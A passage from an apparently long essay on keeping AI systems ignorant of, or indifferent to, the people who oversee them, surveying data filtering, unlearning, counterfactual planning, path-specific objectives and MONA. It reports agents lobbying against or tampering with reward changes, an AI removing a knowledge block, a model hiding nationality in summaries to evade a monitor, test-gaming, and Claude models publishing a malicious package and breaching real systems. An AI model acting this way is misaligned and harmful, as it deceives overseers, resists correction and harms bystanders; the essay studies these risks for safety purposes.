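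The planners could prevent the mistake by giving the AI the figure of 250 passengers per minute. This restricted model of people works as long as the figure stays correct. If many passengers start working from home, the planners have to notice and supply a new figure, because the AI can't derive it from what it knows. The exclusion then takes up the planners' time and also makes the design somewhat worse.

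A personal assistant cannot use this compromise. When someone asks for a quiet hotel, the assistant has to guess how much extra they would pay for quiet and whether a long walk to the station would spoil the trip. The user could specify all of this, but would then be doing most of the assistant's work. The assistant is scored on the user's satisfaction, so nearly everything it needs to know is in the part of the environment it is forbidden to learn about.

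Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well if modelling them is a good idea, and otherwise not at all, so they advise developers to decide early. This choice makes sense for the theorem prover and the assistant, but it is too strict for the transit network, where one figure about passengers prevents a serious mistake and reveals very little about the engineers who will judge the design.

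## Whether the excluded knowledge stays out

Keeping a transit-planning AI ignorant of the engineers who judge its designs helps only if the AI cannot learn about them another way. Language models provide the most direct evidence on whether an exclusion lasts, because researchers can remove a subject from the training text, test what the model knows, and then try to teach it the subject.

### Filtering whole documents

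O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove dual-use biology from training text. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then searched the training text for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed at once because they contained fewer than two of the terms. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, classified the rest. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including harmless ones.

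It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know. The standard test of the excluded subject is multiple choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models kept their abilities in unrelated subjects, but the researchers warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

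The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either. The same articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and they expect that the harder part would be obtaining good text to train on.

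Filtering gives no protection when the missing information is in the prompt. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each question came with a summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well even though they had never learned the subject. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. None of the safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text. This is a serious weakness for any AI that can search the web or keep notes on its supervisor.

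Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. Researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. Knowledge of people would be hard to filter because nearly every document contains some.

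### Filtering single words

A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text and still misses short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as a related subject the model should still learn. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the researchers either replaced them with a blank or let the model read them without training it to predict them.

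Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When they blanked out the medical tokens, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one 30th. Both methods worked better in larger models, because extra size adds much less medical knowledge to a filtered model than to an ordinary one. On questions from two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but no worse in other subjects.

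These results depend on a good classifier. The best one still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added a few more errors, the filter became much less effective. A designer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the classifier misses. Their models were far too small to test this. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) also found that filtering had more effect on larger protein models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. However, further training on relevant data restored what the models had lost.

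### Deleting knowledge after training

Developers can also try to delete knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One widely used method, representation misdirection, trains the model to produce random internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and to process other text as before. The method takes much less compute than training a new model, but its effects are easier to reverse. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token filtering in their largest model as to undo this kind of unlearning.

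*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared four methods in models with about a billion parameters, again using medicine as the unwanted subject. In the table, a higher error means the model gives the correct answer a lower probability than an unfiltered model does. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

| Method | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
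|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

The model with unlearning gave the worst answers to medical questions, but it needed hardly more text to recover that ability than the model with filtering alone. A designer who tests an AI only by asking it questions could therefore believe that knowledge has been thoroughly excluded when it is easy to restore.

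Suppression is Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they removed. This tripled the amount of text needed to undo the filtering in their smallest models and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. But 2 million tokens is still only about as much text as twenty novels. The models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood far more text, though the two counts are not comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a small model can predict the wording of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a larger model answers questions.

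### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers can confine an unwanted subject to a part of the model that they later remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of the model's parameters for that subject. Text labelled as being about the subject changes only the reserved parameters. When the model trains on text labelled as harmless, they set the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

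Confining a subject to a reserved part of the model works better than filtering when the labels miss some documents. Once the labelled text has made the reserved part good at a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed its learning of other subjects by 6 per cent. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after unlearning. It also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering, but the filter had to remove medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well.

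Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained one model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. When half of the training text had no labels, it worked much better than filtering. With its modules off, the model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through.

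Roland and colleagues point out that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate with any method. A module for knowledge about people would probably have this problem, because an AI needs some of that knowledge to understand its instructions. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, using models that had already learned the unwanted subject. The models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts process each token. The researchers copied the experts whose use increased most on hazardous text compared with general text, trained the copies to take over the hazardous subject, and then removed them. For one model with 35 billion parameters, the score on a test of hazardous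 biology fell from 83 to 32 per cent, where guessing gives 25. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score rose to 43 per cent, compared with a rise from 44 to 78 per cent for a model with conventional unlearning.

The removable experts did better in this comparison because Jin and colleagues put them back during the further training and then removed them again. While in place, the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. This would help a developer who continues to train a model before releasing it. The comparison is weaker evidence about what happens if someone else trains the released version, which no longer has the experts.

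### Piecing together a missing fact

Even a perfect filter removes only what the text states, and a model may work out the rest. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time. It could often name a typical food from the city too. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so developers could not have spotted the inference by reading its reasoning.

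Another of their experiments used biased coins. From the results of single flips, models learned something about whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate documents. An AI could learn about its reviewer in the same way. If it submits 20 reports a day and sees only whether the reviewer approves each one, within about a week it has enough evidence to tell a reviewer who approves 70 per cent from one who approves 80. A filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to remove, because no single approval reveals the reviewer's approval rate.

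The models in these experiments were unreliable, especially with complicated patterns. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct anything dangerous, because real training text is much messier than the examples in their experiments. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and current models are far more capable than either.

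*Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* narrows down when models can do this. If a model learned two invented facts from separate documents, it could not combine them without writing out its reasoning. It succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when it already knew one of them from its original training. City 50337 is an example of the last case, because the model already knew where the other cities were. So the hardest facts to censor are probably those that follow from common knowledge and a few hints, as many facts about supervisors do. For example, an AI that knows people get tired and sees that approvals come faster late in the day can guess when reviewers are least careful.

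Models now often write out their reasoning, which helps them combine facts but also lets a monitor read that reasoning. A model may also draw conclusions about its own training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) finds that language models use facts from earlier training to explain later examples, and it cites work in which models could describe the behaviour researchers were training into them.

### Substitutes without a name

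The label "City 50337" indicated that there was something to identify. In a harder experiment, Treutlein and colleagues removed the labels. Each document showed three numbers and three results, all produced by one of two rules, such as "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3". The documents didn't name the rules or indicate that there were two. The models learned to produce the results almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two rules from a list.

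This makes it harder to check for the substitute models that Yudkowsky expected in his basement puzzle, which serve the same function as a forbidden model without being labeled as one. Suppose the designers of the office AI withhold all data about people. To predict the temperature, the AI tracks heat that the radiators and the weather do not explain. If this unexplained heat comes to 2 kilowatts, the AI has in effect counted 20 people, since a person gives off about 100 watts. Yet if its designers ask how many people are in the building, it may truthfully answer that it does not know.

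The designers could look for the substitute directly by comparing the AI's internal numbers with badge counts the AI has never seen. A close match would show that the exclusion has partly failed. Finding no match would be less informative, because the AI might store the same information in a form they did not think to test.

How much harm a substitute for the excluded knowledge does depends on what the designers fear. If they fear manipulation, a count of warm bodies is of little use to the AI. A substitute that predicts which reports a reviewer will approve is much worse. The AI can use it to exploit the reviewer's faults even if it treats the reviewer as a faulty component in the approval process and doesn't know that the component is a person.

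### Limiting what a computation reveals

Filtering cannot stop an AI from reaching a forbidden conclusion by reasoning, as the puzzle about the number 333 illustrates. One alignment researcher therefore designed a scheme for limiting how much an agent's computations reveal about people. The agent must ask an overseer for permission before running a computation. The overseer is a program that predicts at least as well as the agent, and it estimates how much the result would improve its own predictions of a certain person. If the improvement is too large, the overseer refuses. Otherwise the result goes into a store of knowledge that the agent may use.

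Suppose the person approves or rejects the agent's plans, and the overseer gives each outcome a 50 per cent chance. The overseer's uncertainty is then 1 bit. A computation that would let it predict the person's decision with 90 per cent confidence would reduce that uncertainty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. If the limit were 0.1 bits per computation, the overseer would refuse the computation.

The safety argument is that the overseer predicts at least as well as the agent, so if the agent could predict the person from its knowledge, the overseer could too. But the overseer has kept its own uncertainty about the person high, so the agent cannot predict the person either. The agent could still do any amount of thinking about chemistry or engineering.

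The author came to regard the scheme mainly as an exercise in finding flaws, and listed many of them. Some concern the overseer:

- A refusal is itself informative, because it tells the agent that the computation would have revealed something about the person.
- The overseer needs more time as the store grows. With more time to think, it may discover that results it approved long ago reveal a great deal.
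- An overseer that can already predict the person perfectly has nothing left to learn, so it approves everything.
- Total uncertainty can be the wrong thing to measure. The agent might become almost sure whether the person will approve a plan, while becoming less sure how they would word a rejection.

A more dangerous flaw is that the agent may run a very capable program. Such a program could influence the agent through the results it returns, or search for results that the overseer would wrongly approve. The overseer would then have to be reliable even against a program searching for its mistakes.

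The author's most basic objection is that the scheme also forbids useful work. Finding a plan that people want means learning what they would probably approve, which is information about them. A strict limit would therefore block good plans along with manipulative ones. Even an ordinary method for solving equations could exceed the limit, since it would help with predicting people as well as with designing bridges. A looser limit may not prevent manipulation, because simple statistical methods with plenty of data can find ways to influence people without a detailed model of them. The experiments with gameable users support this last point, since a favourite colour was enough information in those experiments.

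The scheme was meant for an extremely capable agent. Some of these flaws would matter less for a weaker one, but the conflict between usefulness and ignorance would remain.

### An AI that notices its blind spot

An AI might also discover that it is missing some knowledge and try to recover it. The discovery is plausible, since Rathi and Radford found that the internal activity of their filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model's did. The difference was smaller in larger models. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, however, so they could recognize the excluded subject but knew little about its content.

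Developers can make use of this. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model with document filtering refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a highly capable AI would go further and remove the block. In its example, an AI's creators have made it value people and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences that might influence it. The AI reads *True Names*, a novella by Vernor Vinge in which hackers pursue a bandit whose slow replies suggest that he is not on Earth. It begins to wonder whether its own creators are who they appear to be, but the block stops it from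 thinking this through. Its creators most likely added the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence that had already influenced the AI would want the same block. Because the AI cares about its real creators, it feels obliged to rule out that possibility, and it can do so only by removing the block.

Here the AI acts out of loyalty, so giving it better goals would not necessarily help. The more familiar worry is that an AI will remove an exclusion to improve its predictions.

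The essay acknowledges that it describes only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. One objection is that removing the block is also risky. Suppose the AI sees a 1 per cent chance that an enemy installed the block, in which case it would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values by leaving the block in place. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 10 units. If it also sees a 5 per cent chance that removing a genuine block would expose it to an equally large loss, its expected loss from removing the block is about 50 units. On these invented figures, it should leave the block alone. But the block prevents the AI from thinking about the danger, so it would have to accept the 5 per cent figure from the people whose identity it doubts.

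The argument may also justify removing more than the block. An enemy that could install a block could also have changed the AI's goals or its memories of its creators, so an AI that removes everything an enemy might have installed would have to remove those too. If it trusts its creators enough to keep the goals they gave it, it could keep the block for the same reason, or ask them about it. The essay's alternative is to make the AI resistant to hostile influence, but its author admits to having no idea how to do that.

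Whether the knowledge stays out also depends on how designers exclude it. In the story, the barrier is inside a mind that can rewrite itself. A model that never received the data has no barrier to remove, and if its weights are fixed, it cannot permanently fill the gap by itself. It can still look for the information, and the open-book test suggests that finding it would be enough. Whether it would look depends on its task. Any fact about its supervisors could help an AI that needs their approval, but would not help one that proves theorems.

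Not every AI will notice that something is missing. Freezing an AI's model can prevent it from seeing the model's errors, as happened with the overconfident manager. An exclusion the AI can't detect may last longer than one it can, but the AI then has no reason to be careful where its model is wrong.

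## Letting the AI learn but planning as if part of the world could not be influenced

Unlike the other ways of excluding part of the world, ignoring does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant. The heating AI can know that cold offices drive people out, as long as it plans as if its choices had no effect on those people. Information that leaks to the AI, or that it infers, therefore does no damage.

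### A learning world and a planning world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes such agents using two worlds. The learning world is the environment the agent observes and acts in. The agent learns from its observations to predict how this environment changes. The planning world is a simulated future the agent builds from those predictions, its present situation and a reward function. At each step, the agent finds the action that earns the most reward in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

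An ordinary agent makes its planning world as accurate as it can, but in counterfactual planning the designer deliberately makes that world inaccurate in some respect. One edit ends the planning world after a few steps, so the agent never starts a project whose benefits would come only later. Another disconnects the emergency stop button in the planning world, although the button still stops the agent in the learning world. The agent then plans as if it will keep working after someone presses the button, so it gains nothing directly by guarding the button.

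Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal that lets people replace its reward function. They need the terminal because the first reward function they write will probably have loopholes. For instance, if they reward the agent for every smiling person, it might give people drugs that make them smile.

Suppose the current reward function pays 1 point per paperclip, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal itself to enter a function that pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step whatever happens. Holtman compares an agent that predicts the terminal accurately with one that plans as if the present reward function will apply forever:

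| How the agent plans | Points for making paperclips | Points for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| With an accurate terminal | 10 now, at most 10 in the next step | 0 now, 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the next step |
| As if the reward function never changes | 10 now, at most 10 in the next step | 0 now, at most 10 in the next step |

The agent with the accurate planning world tampers. It would fight its owners for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning, because 1 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is still 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. The safer agent makes paperclips, because tampering would lose it 10 points and gain it nothing. People can still correct the safer agent, because at every step it builds a new planning world from the function the terminal supplies at that time. When its owners enter a new function, the agent follows it and again plans as if the function will never change.

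Holtman calls this agent indifferent to the terminal's future signal. An agent is indifferent to a variable if its expected reward would stay the same no matter what process determined that variable in the planning world. This is easy to check in a diagram where arrows stand for influences. If the agent's actions can affect a variable but no chain of arrows leads from that variable to a reward, the agent is indifferent to it. Deleting all of an agent's rewards would make it indifferent to everything, so the designer's skill lies in cutting arrows that the agent can do its job without.

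### What an indifferent agent fails to prepare for

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) had already simulated an agent that makes the same choices by a different calculation. The agent runs a factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people worried about global warming normally use the terminal to change the value of a petrol car to −2. In each step, the factory can make 10 cars of either kind, or make 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the change.

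If each round of lobbying delays the change by half a step, two rounds lose the planner 4 points but gain it one more step of petrol production. That step is worth up to 20 points, compared with 10 for electric cars. An ordinary planner therefore lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens. The indifferent planner never lobbied in this simulation, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

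The drawback of indifference is what Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to civil servants who keep paying out a subsidy until the day the policy ends, although they know that it doesn't work. In one simulation, just before the change, the agent stopped production to build extra equipment for petrol cars, which it never used. In another, the equipment for electric cars was going to break at step 10 unless the agent serviced it at step 3. The ordinary planner serviced it, but the indifferent one did not and had nothing worthwhile left to do once the equipment broke.

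This agent had complete knowledge of its world, so more learning would not have helped. Holtman got the agent to resume maintenance by adding a 10,000-point penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars. He also suggests penalties that cover a long list of goals people might later enter, but the designer then has to foresee which abilities the agent will need.

### The people in the planning world

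An edit can also change how the simulated people behave. In a second version of the factory, their terminal does not work in the planning world, so they enter the new reward function and see the agent keep making petrol cars. They conclude that something has broken, and three steps later they attack the factory and disable the petrol equipment.

The real agent takes this attack into account. For some strengths of lobbying, it lobbies real people to delay the change. This defends it against an attack that would never happen, because the real terminal works. When Holtman made lobbying more effective, the agent again did not lobby. He finds this encouraging, but a result from a factory with a handful of possible actions is weak evidence of what a more complicated agent would do.

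Such effects make edits hard to judge by intuition. A designer might give the people in the planning world imaginary weapons, so that the agent expects to lose any fight with them. Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous, because those people already have a reason to attack it and the weapons would give them the means.

An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal may still scrap the terminal for parts, because its metal can be made into paperclips in the planning world too. To prevent this, Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and supply metal nearby that is easier to get. Similarly, an agent might block access to the stop button because it plans to threaten people into helping it make paperclips, and the threat would work better if they couldn't reach the button. The edit removes the agent's direct motive to interfere with the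 terminal or the button, but the designer still has to search for indirect ones.

### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world's state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence can easily harm it. For example, nobody can write down which political beliefs a news recommender should encourage, and a recommender that tried to change people's beliefs could do a lot of harm. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trading program to move it on purpose.

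An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a state z if it could change its expected reward by controlling z separately from the other effects of its action. In a causal diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from the action through z to the reward. A path-specific objective cuts that chain. It scores each action a by the reward that would follow if z developed as it would have done under a default action a₀:

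score(a) = expected reward from a, with z as it would be after a₀

Effects of the action that reach the reward by other routes count as usual. The designer has to estimate what would have happened to z, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- A policy baseline simulates how z would develop if the agent followed a trusted default policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how z normally changes.
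- A fixed baseline assumes that z stays as it is.

The estimate must not depend on the action the agent is scoring, or the incentive returns. Once effects extend beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot provide the estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent's influence. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Several older proposals are special cases of this approach. In one, which uses a frozen preference model, the AI learns what a person likes, saves a copy of what it learned, and is rewarded according to that copy. The copy is a fixed baseline, so the AI gains nothing by changing the person's tastes. The copy can still contain errors for a strong planner to exploit, as frozen reward models do.

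Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. The reward does not penalize pushing, so they also calculate a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected score |
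|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent uses a fixed baseline. When it considers pushing the person and then taking the short path, it assumes that the person will still be standing there, so it expects the plan to earn nothing. If the person is already in the river, the agent notices this and takes the short path. It has no reason to pull the person out, since it plans as if it could not affect where the person is. A simple penalty for pushing would also work here, but the method is meant for harms where nobody knows how large the penalty should be.

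### Recommendations that change people's tastes

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated news recommender. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built the simulation in 2020 to study auto-induced distributional shift, which happens when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender earns a point for each click, and users who click visit more often. Users also become a little more interested in whatever topics they see.

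Training regularly replaces the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best, which rewards any recommender that makes its users more predictable. The path-specific versions instead score recommenders for this selection as if their recommendations had not affected users' tastes. Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. They added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Users' loyalty changed as much as before, which was intended because Farquhar and colleagues did not treat it as delicate.

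Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, context swapping, which moves recommenders to new groups of users at every step so that they rarely benefit from the tastes they have shaped. This slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift then became greater.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation grow more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they keep showing users the same topics. A recommender can therefore change users' tastes without any incentive to do so.

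### When harmless motives are enough

Removing the motive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as robust against unintended side effects. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single counterexample can show that it isn't.

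A control engineer would begin by asking how the delicate state behaves when nobody is steering it. Let z measure how far a user's taste leans towards one topic, and suppose that the lean fades by 10 per cent a week if left alone. A single accidental push then dies away. But the recommender still observes z and responds to it, so there is still a feedback loop. If it matches its articles to the user's taste and this adds 15 per cent a week to the lean, the result is

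next z = 0.9z + 0.15z = 1.05z

After 50 weeks the lean is more than 11 times as large, although the recommender never planned to increase it. If its articles followed the user's taste less closely and added only 5 per cent, the lean would fade. The figures are invented, but they show why the designer has to check the user and the recommender together. Removing the agent's motive to influence the user changes how it chooses its actions, but the feedback loop between them can still be unstable.

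Some side effects are also worse than random ones. The articles that most interest a user may happen to be the most likely to radicalise them. A recommender that maximises only today's clicks will then push the user steadily in one direction. Penalising the recommender for changing people's tastes, an obvious remedy, would give it an incentive to control those tastes. It might, for example, score higher by discouraging interests that people would have developed by themselves.

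In some ways, ignoring requires more of the designer than withholding does, because the designer has to decide which states are delicate, draw the causal diagram and find a way to observe things like beliefs. The AI also keeps its full model of people, so ignoring does nothing to prevent mindcrime and is very vulnerable to the kind of accident that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. If a programming error replaces a₀ with a, the AI becomes an ordinary planner with an excellent understanding of the people around it.

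### Related tests on language models

The closest tests on language models concern a method that removes a different incentive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to maximise only the reward for its present step. An overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful the step is likely to be, without seeing what follows. The model may know how to set up a trick that increases its later reward, but the training does not reward it for doing so, which in effect makes the model's own future the protected part of the world.

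The MONA researchers trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on its own tests but higher on the researchers' hidden tests.

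In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

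The protection depended on how the overseer formed its rating. In one variation, the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the rating. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. A path-specific objective would fail for the same reason if its baseline depended on the agent's action.

MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to flatter or mislead the human supervisors who rate its current step, because their rating is part of that step. And a model that can learn only plans its overseer finds promising will miss good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could find anything like the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend the method for current systems.

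An agent may do its job less often with a learned overseer than with a perfect one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small simulated world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and collecting its reward twice. In the original data, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the job properly 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best learned overseer, Heath's agent also never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of this loss may come from too little training.

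These tests are small, and none of them involves protecting a person's beliefs or tastes. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, offers a way to check whether larger models still have a motive to manipulate people. It compares how agents behave when a permitted action would help with their task and when the same kind of action would be useless. If an agent manipulates people only when doing so is useful, it still has the motive.

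### Models that believed they were in a simulation

An agent that plans with an altered model of the world still acts in the real world. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems after their instructions had misinformed them about their surroundings. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. The models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

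In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under the missing package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation.

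Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models acted on a false belief. The September assessment partly withdrew that explanation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

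Correcting the belief did not reliably correct the behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 decided to publish the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its test environment about as often. Telling it unmistakably that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package there, but in 22 per cent of replays it searched for a simulated place to publish it instead.

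Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model kept using the system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the false instructions. The replays used edited records of a few incidents, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

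Harm to outsiders does not count for a model that treats everything around it as simulated, much as changes in the staff's behaviour do not count for an AI that ignores them. The 15 systems that installed the package were not the model's target, but were harmed as a side effect of a plan that made sense in a world without bystanders. The internet is not stable in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's sense, because a malicious package does damage regardless of whom its author meant to reach.

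A designed exclusion of this kind would differ from the Mythos 5 case because the designer would choose what the planning world leaves out and could study the likely side effects beforehand. In that case, neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the internet connection. With a designed exclusion, the AI's beliefs would also remain accurate, so supervisors could ask it what its plan would really do. Mythos 5's stated beliefs were wrong and could mislead others. A new monitor that Anthropic later tried, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the attack because it concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

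In this respect, the incidents are closer to withholding, except that a false statement took the place of the missing fact. They weaken the hope that an AI will notice a gap in its picture of the world and become more careful. An internal research model did stop when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time. It stopped much more reliably when Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end a task that had become impossible. With the new instructions, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where it lost its original target.
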